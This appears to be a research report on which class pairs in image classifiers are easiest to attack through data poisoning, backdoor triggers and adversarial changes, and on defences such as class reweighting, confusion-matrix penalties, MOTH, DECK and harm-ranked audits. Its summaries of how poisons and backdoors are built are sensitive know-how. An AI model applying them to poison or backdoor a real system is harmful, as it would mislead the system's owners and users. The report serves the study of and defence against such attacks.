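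The nearest-class attack compares targets for a single source class, while the three CIFAR-10 pairs tested by Tolpegin and colleagues each have a different source class, so the two sets of results don't conflict. The three pairs can't show whether planes would have been harder to pass off as frogs than as birds. The classes in each pair also look alike or share a background, and the scratch attack by Jere and colleagues needed fewer queries than expected for all three pairs. The experiment by Tolpegin and colleagues therefore has no truly distant pair, even though the pairs' error counts without poisoning differ more than tenfold.

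Xie and colleagues also describe an attack that flips labels into rare classes, rather than choosing a target by similarity. It works best when the attacker holds most of the rare examples, because honest participants who have many of them undo the damage.

### Correctly labelled poisons

An attacker may have no control over the labels, for example when people check them by hand. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) altered training images so slightly that their labels still looked right. A network trained on them then misclassified one chosen, unaltered test image. Its program simulated two steps of training on the altered images, checked the effect on the test image, and adjusted the alterations accordingly. It used 24 networks at different stages of training so that the alterations would also work on other networks.

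*MetaPoison* uses "target" for the test image that the attacker wants misclassified. In this report's terms, its "target class" is the source class, and the class of the poisoned images is, in most experiments, the target class. When poisoned dog images attack a "target bird", the source class is bird and the target class is dog.

Huang and colleagues tried all 100 combinations of CIFAR-10 classes, ten of which pair a class with itself and succeed trivially. The attack could succeed for every pair. Frog was the easiest source class to get misclassified, and truck was the hardest. Truck was also the hardest target class, while car, cat, deer, frog and horse tied for the easiest.

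Similarity between two classes can't explain this pattern on its own. Cars and trucks are among the pairs that CIFAR-10 networks confuse most, yet they are at opposite ends of the ranking of targets. There could still be an effect in individual cells of the grid that the averages don't show, such as trucks being easier to pass off as cars than as deer. Huang and colleagues don't compare the grid with the network's clean errors.

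The patterns from other kinds of attack don't carry over well either. Car was also the easiest target in the scratch attack, but deer was the second-hardest there and is one of the easiest here.

The grid is a rough measurement. Each pair has ten results, because the researchers attacked five test images and trained two networks per image. To save time, they used only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set and let themselves alter 10 percent of the images. If that means 10 percent of the reduced set, they could alter 500 images, which is as many as the target class contains. An attacker who could alter fewer images might find larger differences between pairs.

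Huang and colleagues conclude that success depends more on the individual test image than on the pair of classes. When they tried to have 20 different planes classified as frogs, the success rate varied widely from one plane to the next. In the grid, they used the first five test images of each class, so the finding that frogs are easy and trucks are hard is based on five images of each. The ranking of targets is more reliable because each target was tested on images from nine other classes.

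The large differences between images make sense if the attack only has to move the decision boundary past one image. A plane image whose logit for plane is only slightly higher than its logit for frog is then easy to attack, even if the model rarely confuses planes with frogs. For such an attack, the logits of the chosen image should predict success better than any entry in the confusion matrix.

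The choice of pair may matter least when the victim fine-tunes a pre-trained network. There, the attack had a 100 percent success rate with about 25 poisoned images out of 50,000, so a better choice of pair could not have raised it. When the victim trained from scratch, altering 1 percent of the images gave success rates of 40 to 90 percent, depending on the network and on which of two pairs the researchers tested.

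An attacker can also spread the poisons over all ten classes instead of using only the target class. Huang and colleagues altered 10 percent of the training images this way to try to make networks classify birds as each of the nine other classes. The networks gave the intended label 40 to 50 percent of the time on average, and for most of the nine targets it was the most common label. So the attacker isn't limited to the classes that birds resemble.

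### Similar and dissimilar pairs with a trigger

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) provides the most direct comparison of similar and dissimilar classes, using a backdoor attack that also keeps the labels correct. Its poisoned images look like the target class to a person, but their features resemble those of source images with a small coloured patch. The patch never appears in the training data. The researchers trained a new last layer on a frozen AlexNet to distinguish the source class from the target class, then pasted the patch on new source images.

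They did this for ten random pairs of ImageNet classes, ten hand-picked pairs and ten pairs of dog breeds. The table shows how many of the patched source images the network still labelled correctly.

| Pairs | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Random, such as coffeepot and Scottish deerhound | 98.7% | 43.7% |
| Picked by hand, such as school bus and bullet train | 99.7% | 42.8% |
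| Dog breeds, such as Yorkshire terrier and Norfolk terrier | 94.7% | 41.9% |

The network confused the dog breeds more often before the attack, but poisoning reduced its accuracy to almost the same level in all three groups, so similarity made little difference. However, results varied a lot between pairs, with a standard deviation of 15 points among the random ones, so a comparison of ten pairs per group could miss a difference of up to about 10 points. The network also had only two classes to choose from, so every error counted as a success. With more classes, it might have classified some of the patched terriers as a third breed.

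### Distant targets

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, argue that a distant target is better. They study backdoors with a single trigger and several target classes, where an image's true class determines which target the model outputs. For example, the same patch might make the model label cats as ships and birds as trucks.

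In their view, a network learns to classify cats and dogs with the trigger as "truck" more easily than as "bird", because the features of cats and dogs are closer to those of birds, and this overlap interferes with learning the link between the trigger and its target. For CIFAR-10 with one target per class, the mapping they consider best sends all four vehicle classes to animals, four of the six animal classes to vehicles, and the other two, frog and horse, to each other. An attacker choosing targets from a confusion matrix would do nearly the opposite.

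Wang and colleagues tested the idea by comparing different mappings on CIFAR-10. Mappings with a greater total distance between sources and targets tended to have higher success rates, with a correlation of 0.416. Distance would then account for about 17 percent of the variation. They say the correlation is not statistically significant, but not how many mappings they compared. A correlation of this size is normally significant at the usual 5 percent level with 23 or more data points, so either they compared few mappings or they are using "significant" loosely. The result also concerns whole mappings, so it doesn't show that each distant pair was easier than each close one.

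Their full method chooses distant targets and, when there are fewer targets than classes, also assigns similar source classes to the same target. To separate the effects of these two changes, they ran the attack on CIFAR-100 with only one change at a time and assigned the rest at random.

| Number of targets | Loss in success rate without grouping | Loss in success rate without distant targets |
|---|---|---|
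| 20 | 23.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 100 | Less than 1 point | 7.1 points |

With 20 targets, nearly all the benefit came from grouping. With 100 targets, every class has its own target and no groups can form, so the 7.1 points can be credited to distance. This is better evidence than the correlation, and it shows that distance gives a modest advantage in that setting. Most of the method's larger gains come from grouping, which relies on similarity between source classes rather than between source and target.

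### Why a trigger can change the direction

When an attacker flips some dog labels to "cat", nothing in an image shows whether its label is false. Unless the network memorises individual images, it can fit the false labels only by becoming more likely to classify dogs in general as cats. This shifts the existing boundary between the two classes, and a confusable pair has many images close to that boundary.

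Even then, the most confused pair won't necessarily gain the most errors. In the earlier example with two bell curves, a small shift in both boundaries adds more errors for "dog", but a larger shift adds far more for "truck". Different pairs could therefore gain the most errors at different levels of poisoning.

A trigger, such as a patch, marks the poisoned images, so the network can keep classifying ordinary cats correctly and learn an exception for cats with the patch. Unlike a natural backdoor, this weakness is new, so the attack's success depends on how easily the trigger can outweigh the evidence for the true class without being confused with the features of the true or target class.

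The last layer shows how this can favour a distant target. In the earlier example, the cat photograph was closer to the truck boundary than to the dog boundary, although "truck" had the lower score. A trigger that moves the features by one unit in the best direction for each target would take the photograph to the truck boundary but only halfway to the dog boundary. The dog boundary is farther away because similar classes have similar weights, so a feature that supports one tends to support the other too. The example doesn't prove that distant targets are easier, because training on poisoned data also changes the weights, but it shows that a small margin doesn't guarantee an easy target.

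The advantage of distant targets may also be specific to backdoors with several targets. These are harder to plant because the network has to recognise both the trigger and the image's true class. Wang and colleagues compared backdoors with different numbers of targets on CIFAR-10, using ordinary mappings and poisoning 0.2 percent of the training images. The attack succeeded 87.8 percent of the time with one target for all classes, 50.7 percent with five targets and 43.8 percent with ten. A backdoor with a single target is easy to plant in almost any class, so the attacker has little to gain from choosing a near or a distant one.

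## How can confusable class pairs be protected?

Adversarial training is the usual defence against altered inputs. Each step alters a batch of training images to fool the current network, then trains the network to label them correctly. Researchers judge the result by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still labels correctly under attack. They usually average this over all classes, so a class can have hardly any protection even when the average is high.

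Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD. The network still labelled 71.9 percent of ships correctly, but only 21.2 percent of cats.

A defence with a better average can also protect its weakest class less well. In the same study, TRADES, a common form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on ordinary images against robustness, averaged 49.5 percent under AutoAttack, compared with 46.6 percent for the study's own method. But TRADES scored 24.5 percent on its weakest class, while the study's method scored 32.3 percent.

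Bigger networks and more training data don't close the gap between average accuracy under attack and accuracy on the weakest class. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, tested a much larger network whose training data included a million artificial images. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, its accuracy averaged 63.3 percent but was 35.1 percent on its weakest class. On Tiny-ImageNet, another strong network averaged 31.3 percent but misclassified every attacked image from at least one class.

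Worst-class figures are coarse when there are many classes. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class and Tiny-ImageNet has 50, so one image changes the result by 1 or 2 points, respectively. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) therefore reports the worst tenth of the classes on these datasets instead of the worst class.

### From weak classes to weak pairs

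Robust accuracy counts any wrong label as an error, so it describes a source class and not a pair. It does set a ceiling for every pair that starts from that class. If no attack can make the network mislabel a certain cat, no attack can get that cat labelled "truck" either. With a robust accuracy of 18.8 percent for cats, at most 81.2 percent of them can reach any particular target under the same cap. Raising robust accuracy to 32.3 percent lowers the ceiling to 67.7 percent. (This assumes that the test found every image that can be attacked.)

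But a lower ceiling may not reduce the attack's success rate on the class pair that matters. If an attacker could get 30 percent of cats labelled "truck" before the improvement, the figure could still be 30 percent afterwards, because the images that became safe may all have been ones the attacker could only get labelled "dog".

### Giving weak classes more weight

The simplest remedy is to weight each class's training loss, with larger weights for weak classes. Zhi and colleagues' method, Class Optimal Distribution Adversarial Training (CODAT), chooses the weights that maximize the total loss, within a limit on how unequal the weights may be. The network then trains to reduce this worst-case total.

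Let R_k be the average loss on attacked images of class k, K the number of classes, and w_k the weight of class k. The weights add up to 1 and must satisfy

K·Σₖ (w_k − 1/K)² ≤ η

where η is the limit. At η = 0 all classes count equally, as in ordinary adversarial training. For larger values, the solution is

w_k = (1/K)·[ 1 + √η·(R_k − mean loss) / (standard deviation of the losses) ]

Suppose the losses are 2.0 for cats, 1.6 for dogs and 0.6 for trucks. Their mean is 1.4 and their standard deviation is about 0.59. With η = 0.3, the value Zhi and colleagues chose for ResNet-18, the weights are about 0.52 for cats, 0.40 for dogs and 0.09 for trucks. The weighted total is 1.72, which equals the mean loss plus √η times the standard deviation. So CODAT amounts to adding a penalty for unequal losses, and the program doesn't have to search for the weights.

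The formula gives the true worst case only if every weight is zero or higher. With η = 0.8, which Zhi and colleagues used for a larger network, the same three losses give trucks a weight of −0.07, so training would push the network to do worse on trucks.

In the table, the figure before each arrow is for ordinary adversarial training and the figure after it is for CODAT. All attacks used AutoAttack and could change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255.

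| Dataset and network | Ordinary images, average | Attacked images, average | Attacked images, weakest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.8% → 80.6% | 47.0% → 46.6% | 18.8% → 32.3% |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 86.6% → 83.9% | 47.5% → 50.2% | 22.3% → 33.4% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 92.7% → 91.7% | 47.3% → 46.3% | 31.9% → 38.6% |
| STL-10, ResNet-18 | 64.3% → 60.1% | 33.9% → 29.5% | 5.8% → 13.3% |
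| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 57.5% → 55.9% | 22.2% → 22.9% | 1% → 2% |

CODAT lowers accuracy on ordinary images by 1 to 4 points, and some strong classes lose a little robustness. The gain for the weakest class is large everywhere except on CIFAR-100, where it amounts to one image. Zhi and colleagues chose η after comparing 20 values on CIFAR-10, apparently using the same test images as for the reported results, so the gains on that dataset may be slightly overstated.

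Every misclassified cat counts the same under these weights, whichever class the network chose. An owner who cares only about cats classified as "truck" therefore has to accept the trade-offs of protecting against every other cat error too.

### Penalising the confusion matrix

Reweighting can also favour the wrong class. Jin and colleagues found that the weakest class on the training images may not be the weakest on the test images, and that two earlier reweighting methods made the mismatch worse. Their own method therefore adds a penalty based on the whole adversarial confusion matrix.

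They put the true classes in the columns, the reverse of the tables so far, and set the diagonal to zero. Each column then adds up to the error rate of one class, and the largest column sum is the worst class error. Suppose an attack makes a two-class network label 30 percent of cats "dog" and 10 percent of dogs "cat":

| Predicted class | True cat | True dog |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 0 |
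| Column sum | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The worst class error is 0.3. The penalty instead uses the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. This matrix turns the vector (x, y) into (0.1y, 0.3x). Among vectors of length 1, (1, 0) gives the longest result, (0, 0.3), so the spectral norm is also 0.3.

For K classes, the worst class error is at most √K times the spectral norm. Multiplying the matrix by a list with a 1 for the worst class and zeros elsewhere gives that class's column, so the column's length can't exceed the spectral norm. The class's error is the sum of the column's K non-negative entries, which is at most √K times the column's length. In the example, the bound is √2 × 0.3, or about 0.42, and the actual error is 0.3.

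With ten classes, the bound allows the worst class error to be up to about 3.2 times the spectral norm. Jin and colleagues generated a million random ten-class matrices and found a ratio of at most 1.16, so they consider the bound tight. But the bound is loose when one class is far weaker than the rest and needs protection, and random matrices rarely include such a class. For example, if an attack affected only cats and caused 8 percent of them to be misclassified as each of the nine other classes, the worst class error would be 0.72 and the spectral norm only 0.24, a ratio of 3.

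Transposing a matrix doesn't change its spectral norm, so the penalty also discourages absorbing classes. If each of nine classes lost 8 percent of its images to "dog" and there were no other errors, the spectral norm would again be 0.24, although no class would have an error rate above 8 percent.

A program can't reduce the spectral norm directly, because the cells count errors and a count doesn't change smoothly with the network's weights. Jin and colleagues get around this in two steps:

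1. They replace each cell with a smooth measure of how far the network's probabilities on the misclassified images are from the correct labels.
2. They weight each cell by how much a small increase in its error rate would raise the spectral norm.

In the two-class example, the second step gives all the weight to cats labelled "dog" and none to dogs labelled "cat". Unlike CODAT, this penalty can therefore treat two errors from the same class differently. But the weights depend on the size and position of the errors in the matrix, so a rare error with serious consequences gets little weight.

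Jin and colleagues added the penalty while fine-tuning existing networks for two passes through the training data. On CIFAR-10, it raised a TRADES network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 23.2 to 36.3 percent on the weakest class and from 52.5 to 53.5 percent on average. For a stronger network, accuracy on the weakest class rose from 25.8 to 37.6 percent, while the average fell from 56.2 to 54.5 percent. The large network trained with a million artificial images improved from 35.1 to 39.3 percent on its weakest class, but its average accuracy fell by 0.6 points under attack and 0.3 points on ordinary images.

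These improvements are large compared with uncorrected networks but small compared with reweighting. The best earlier method in the same comparison reached 35.4 and 37.0 percent on the weakest class of the first two networks. With 1,000 test images per class, the new method is ahead by only nine and six images, which could easily be chance. The adversarial confusion matrix looks more uniform after the training, but it shows where attacks happened to land, and an attacker with a fixed target may have other options.

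### Errors that leave a class and errors that enter it

*Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* treats the two directions as separate problems. Its method runs PGD step by step on each training image until the network's prediction changes. It keeps the last version the network labelled correctly and the first it got wrong, so both lie close to the decision boundary.

One part of the loss deals with errors leaving a class. It trains the network to label the last correct version correctly and to give the first wrong version probabilities close to those of the original image. Images from easily attacked classes are therefore changed less during training than images from harder ones, and the network isn't trained on images far beyond the boundary. The other part deals with errors entering a class. It pushes the probabilities for both versions towards an even spread over all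 classes, so that attacks no longer favour a few targets.

The second part could hurt an owner who worries about one particular error. Suppose an attack makes the network mislabel 60 percent of cats, with 40 percent of all cats labeled "dog" and 1 percent labeled "truck". Spreading the same errors evenly over the nine wrong classes would raise the share labeled "truck" to 6.7 percent. Balancing errors is an improvement only if all errors are about equally harmful.

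The paper reports gains of 5 to 10 points in worst-class accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette. Zhi and colleagues reran the method and got mixed results. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it raised accuracy on the weakest class from 18.8 to 21.9 percent under AutoAttack and ordinary accuracy from 83.8 to 86.5 percent, but lowered average robustness by about 2 points. On SVHN, which the original paper didn't use, the weakest class fell from 31.9 to 15.8 percent and the average from 47.3 to 24.6 percent. On STL-10, the weakest class fell from 5.8 to 3.9 percent. Zhi and colleagues were testing a competing method and may not have tuned this one for each dataset, but their results are a good reason to test it again before relying on it.

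### Training against chosen pairs

A more direct way to protect a vulnerable pair is to require a larger margin between its two classes. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026) does this for datasets with a few common classes and many rare ones. It selects ordered source-target pairs based on how often attacked images of the source are classified as the target, how much more common the target is, and how close the two classes are in the network's features. It then corrects the margins for those pairs. Selecting pairs makes sense because weighting a rare class as a whole ignores which common class its images are mistaken for.

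Results on ordinary, unattacked images give reason for caution about protecting specific pairs. *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition* (2026) used held-out images to identify pairs of letters that are often confused, then trained a network with extra margins for those pairs. This changed how the errors were distributed over the selected pairs but brought no statistically reliable gain overall. Part of the improvement on one pair may come from more errors on another.

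*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) selects class pairs by how harmful an error would be instead of how much the classifier confuses them. The classifier's owner assigns a cost to each error from a source class to a target class, with zero for errors an attacker would have no significant reason to cause. The aim is to make the network resist the costly errors while keeping about the same overall accuracy. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer, which makes it possible to guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter that answer. This approach comes closest to the problem of protecting a specific pair.

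### Making whole classes harder to move

A fixed pattern needs a different defence because it exploits a small class distance. This distance is the size of the smallest change that, when applied to all images of one class, moves most of them into another. Model Orthogonalization (MOTH) is designed to increase it. For a pair of classes, MOTH finds one patch that moves images from the first class to the second and another that does the reverse. It then adds the patches to training images, keeps the correct labels and continues training. Since a network with many classes has too many pairs to treat, MOTH works on one pair at a time, choosing the pair with the largest expected increase in distance.

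That rule favours pairs that are easy to improve. It could take a long time to select a pair that is harmful to confuse but has little room for improvement, so an owner might prefer to choose the pairs by hand.

*DECK* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to changes that affect the whole image, such as a shift in colour tone. One such change made an ordinary ImageNet network label 96 percent of the validation images of a fish as a bird, even though the pictures still looked like fish. Counting changed pixels is useless here because nearly all of them change. *DECK* instead measures the distance between two images by how much their features differ in a separate pre-trained network.

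DECK works in three stages:

1. An encoder, taken from a trained ImageNet network, turns an image into features. A second network, the decoder, learns to turn features back into an image.
2. Between the two, DECK inserts a layer that alters the features. It adjusts this layer until the decoded images of one class get the label of another, while penalising visible changes to the content.
3. It trains the network under protection on these images with their correct labels, then searches for new changes that work on the improved network.

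The owner needs only about 5 percent of the original training data to use DECK. Across nine datasets and 15 network designs, DECK increased class distance by 59.65 percent on average and reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent. In a more detailed comparison, class distance increased by about 61 percent for normally trained networks and 26 percent for adversarially trained ones. When Tao and colleagues used DECK on 50 networks with planted backdoors that alter the whole image, the attacks' average success rate fell from 99.06 to 1.94 percent.

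Larger distances could also help backdoor scanners, because a planted trigger stands out more when unpoisoned classes are far apart. DECK removed all the false alarms from the best scanner in TrojAI, a US government competition.

DECK doesn't cover small patches, which Tao and colleagues leave to MOTH. Some individual pairs may also hardly improve, despite the average increase of 60 percent. An attacker who computes a different change for each image may still succeed, so an owner worried about that attack has to test for it separately.

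### What GF-Score certifies

All these methods change the network during training. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, offer a way to examine each class of a finished network without attacking it. For an image that the network labels correctly, the score is

√(π/2) × (probability of the true class − highest probability of any other class)

and for a mislabelled image it is zero. The score for a class is the average over its images. Shah and colleagues describe the score of an image as a certified lower bound on the size of the change needed to alter its label, measured as the overall length of the change. A class score would then be the average of these guarantees, and it would not mean that every image in the class has that much protection.

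They applied it to 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks. Cat had the lowest score in 13 of the CIFAR-10 networks and dog in the other four. Two of the ImageNet networks had at least one class with a score that rounded to 0.000. Shah and colleagues calculate that with 1,000 images per class, all ten CIFAR-10 scores should be within 0.069 of their true values, with 95 percent confidence. In each of the four networks where dog came last, cat was less than 0.02 ahead, so the order of the two is uncertain. For ImageNet, with 50 images in each of 1,000 classes, the same formula gives a margin of error of about 0.41.

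They also report that more robust networks tend to be less equal across classes, but this depends on the measure. The gap between the strongest and weakest class grows with the average score, but it can grow simply because all scores are higher. Their other measure, a Gini coefficient like the one economists use for incomes, adjusts for this and is mostly lower for more robust networks. Among the ImageNet networks, the one with the highest average score has the lowest Gini coefficient (0.299), and the one with the lowest average has the highest (0.454).

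The certificate is doubtful because the score depends on the softmax temperature. The cat photograph from the first section, with probabilities of 70.5 percent for cat and 26 percent for dog, gets a score of about 0.56. At a temperature of 2 the score is 0.27, and at 0.1 it is 1.25. Changing the temperature doesn't change the network's prediction for any image, so the smallest change to this photograph that would alter its prediction also stays the same. A score of 1.25 is a true guarantee only if the boundary is at least that far away, and nothing in the formula ensures this. Shah and colleagues choose the temperature that makes the scores agree best with the networks' accuracy on ordinary images. This improves the ranking of networks (the correlation with a ranking by attack rises from 0.662 to 0.871 on CIFAR-10), but it doesn't make the bound valid.

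Even a valid bound would provide little information about specific class pairs. The score uses only the strongest rival class, which may be "dog" for one cat image and "frog" for the next, and the class average mixes them. If no change below a certain size can alter an image's label, none can switch it to "truck" or any other target. But a low score for cats would not show whether "truck" is easy to reach or only "dog" is.

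### Merging labels, abstaining and checking again

If a system handles laptops and notebooks in the same way, its owner can remove the confusion between them by merging the two labels into one, such as "computer". The owner can retrain the classifier with the merged label or, without any training, add the two probabilities together. Adding them can also change other answers. For example, an image with probabilities of 0.3 for laptop, 0.3 for notebook and 0.4 for desk is classified as a desk before the merger and as a computer afterwards.

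Merging classes doesn't prevent attacks that move an input out of the merged class. It can also make the merged class an easier target, since an attacker who wants any computer label can succeed by reaching either of the old ones. In the earlier attacks on ImageNet networks, "Labrador retriever" was hard to make the top prediction but was often in the top five, so a single label for all dogs would probably have been much easier to reach.

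A second option is to let the model abstain, giving no answer when its two highest class scores are too close. This catches many ordinary mistakes near a boundary, but it also withholds some correct answers. It is less effective against an attacker. Attacks can cause confident misclassifications, as Shah and colleagues note, and an attacker who knows the rule can keep altering the input after the label changes, until the scores are far enough apart.

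In an earlier example, a change of 0.5 brought a cat image with a margin of 4 to the boundary with "dog". Suppose the system answers only if the top class leads the second by at least 30 percentage points. If cat and dog are the only classes that matter, "dog" needs 65 percent, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.62 in logits. The attacker then has to reduce the margin by 4.62 instead of 4, which takes a change of about 0.58 instead of 0.5. An attacker who only wants to block the correct answer now needs a change of only 0.42, which makes the system abstain.

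The third option is a second check for selected pairs, by a person, another sensor or another model. *Intervening in Black Box* (2025), for example, ranks pairs by how often a model misclassifies one class as the other on validation images, then considers only the most confused classes for correction. This is reasonable for ordinary errors, but it misses pairs that are rarely confused without an attack.

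It is safer to get a second opinion on every input that receives the high-stakes target label than only on those where two classes score closely, because the narrower rule misses confident wrong answers. If the system processes 10,000 images a day and gives 2 percent of them that label, this means 200 checks a day. A second model built on the same backbone may make the same mistake. A person would usually identify a faintly altered image correctly, since it still shows the source class, but may be less help against an attack that covers part of the object.

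### An audit that ranks pairs by harm

An owner with limited time has to decide which pairs to protect first. One way is to multiply the targeted success rate by the harm that one such error would cause. Here are two invented pairs:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean confusion rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| Targeted success rate | 90% | 40% |
| Harm of one error | 1 | 100 |
| Harm × targeted success | 0.9 | 40 |

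Pair A could be two breeds of dog in a photo app, and pair B a stop sign read as a speed limit sign. Pair A has 50 times the clean confusion rate and more than twice the attack success rate, so ranking by either rate puts it first. But pair B's expected harm per attack is about 44 times as high. Its expected harm is also higher without an attacker, since 0.1 percent times 100 is 0.1 and 5 percent times 1 is 0.05.

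The harm figures are guesses, but they don't have to be precise to rank the pairs. Pair B ranks above pair A as long as one of its errors is at least 2.25 times as harmful as one of pair A's. The success rate can also be rough. If 20 of 50 attacks on pair B succeeded, the 95 percent interval runs from about 26 to 55 percent, and even the lower end gives a score of 26.

The audit should report a separate success rate for each route, and the owner should give more weight to the routes a real attacker could use. Poisoning doesn't fit the table in the same way, because it changes the model the owner has tested. With 1000 classes, nobody can attack every ordered pair thoroughly, so the owner should list the harmful errors first and attack only those.

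The same calculation helps in choosing a defence. If the two pairs face equally many attacks, a method that halves the attack success rate for pair A lowers the combined score by 0.45. A method that reduces the rate for pair B from 40 to 35 percent lowers the score by 5, even if the model's average robustness doesn't change.
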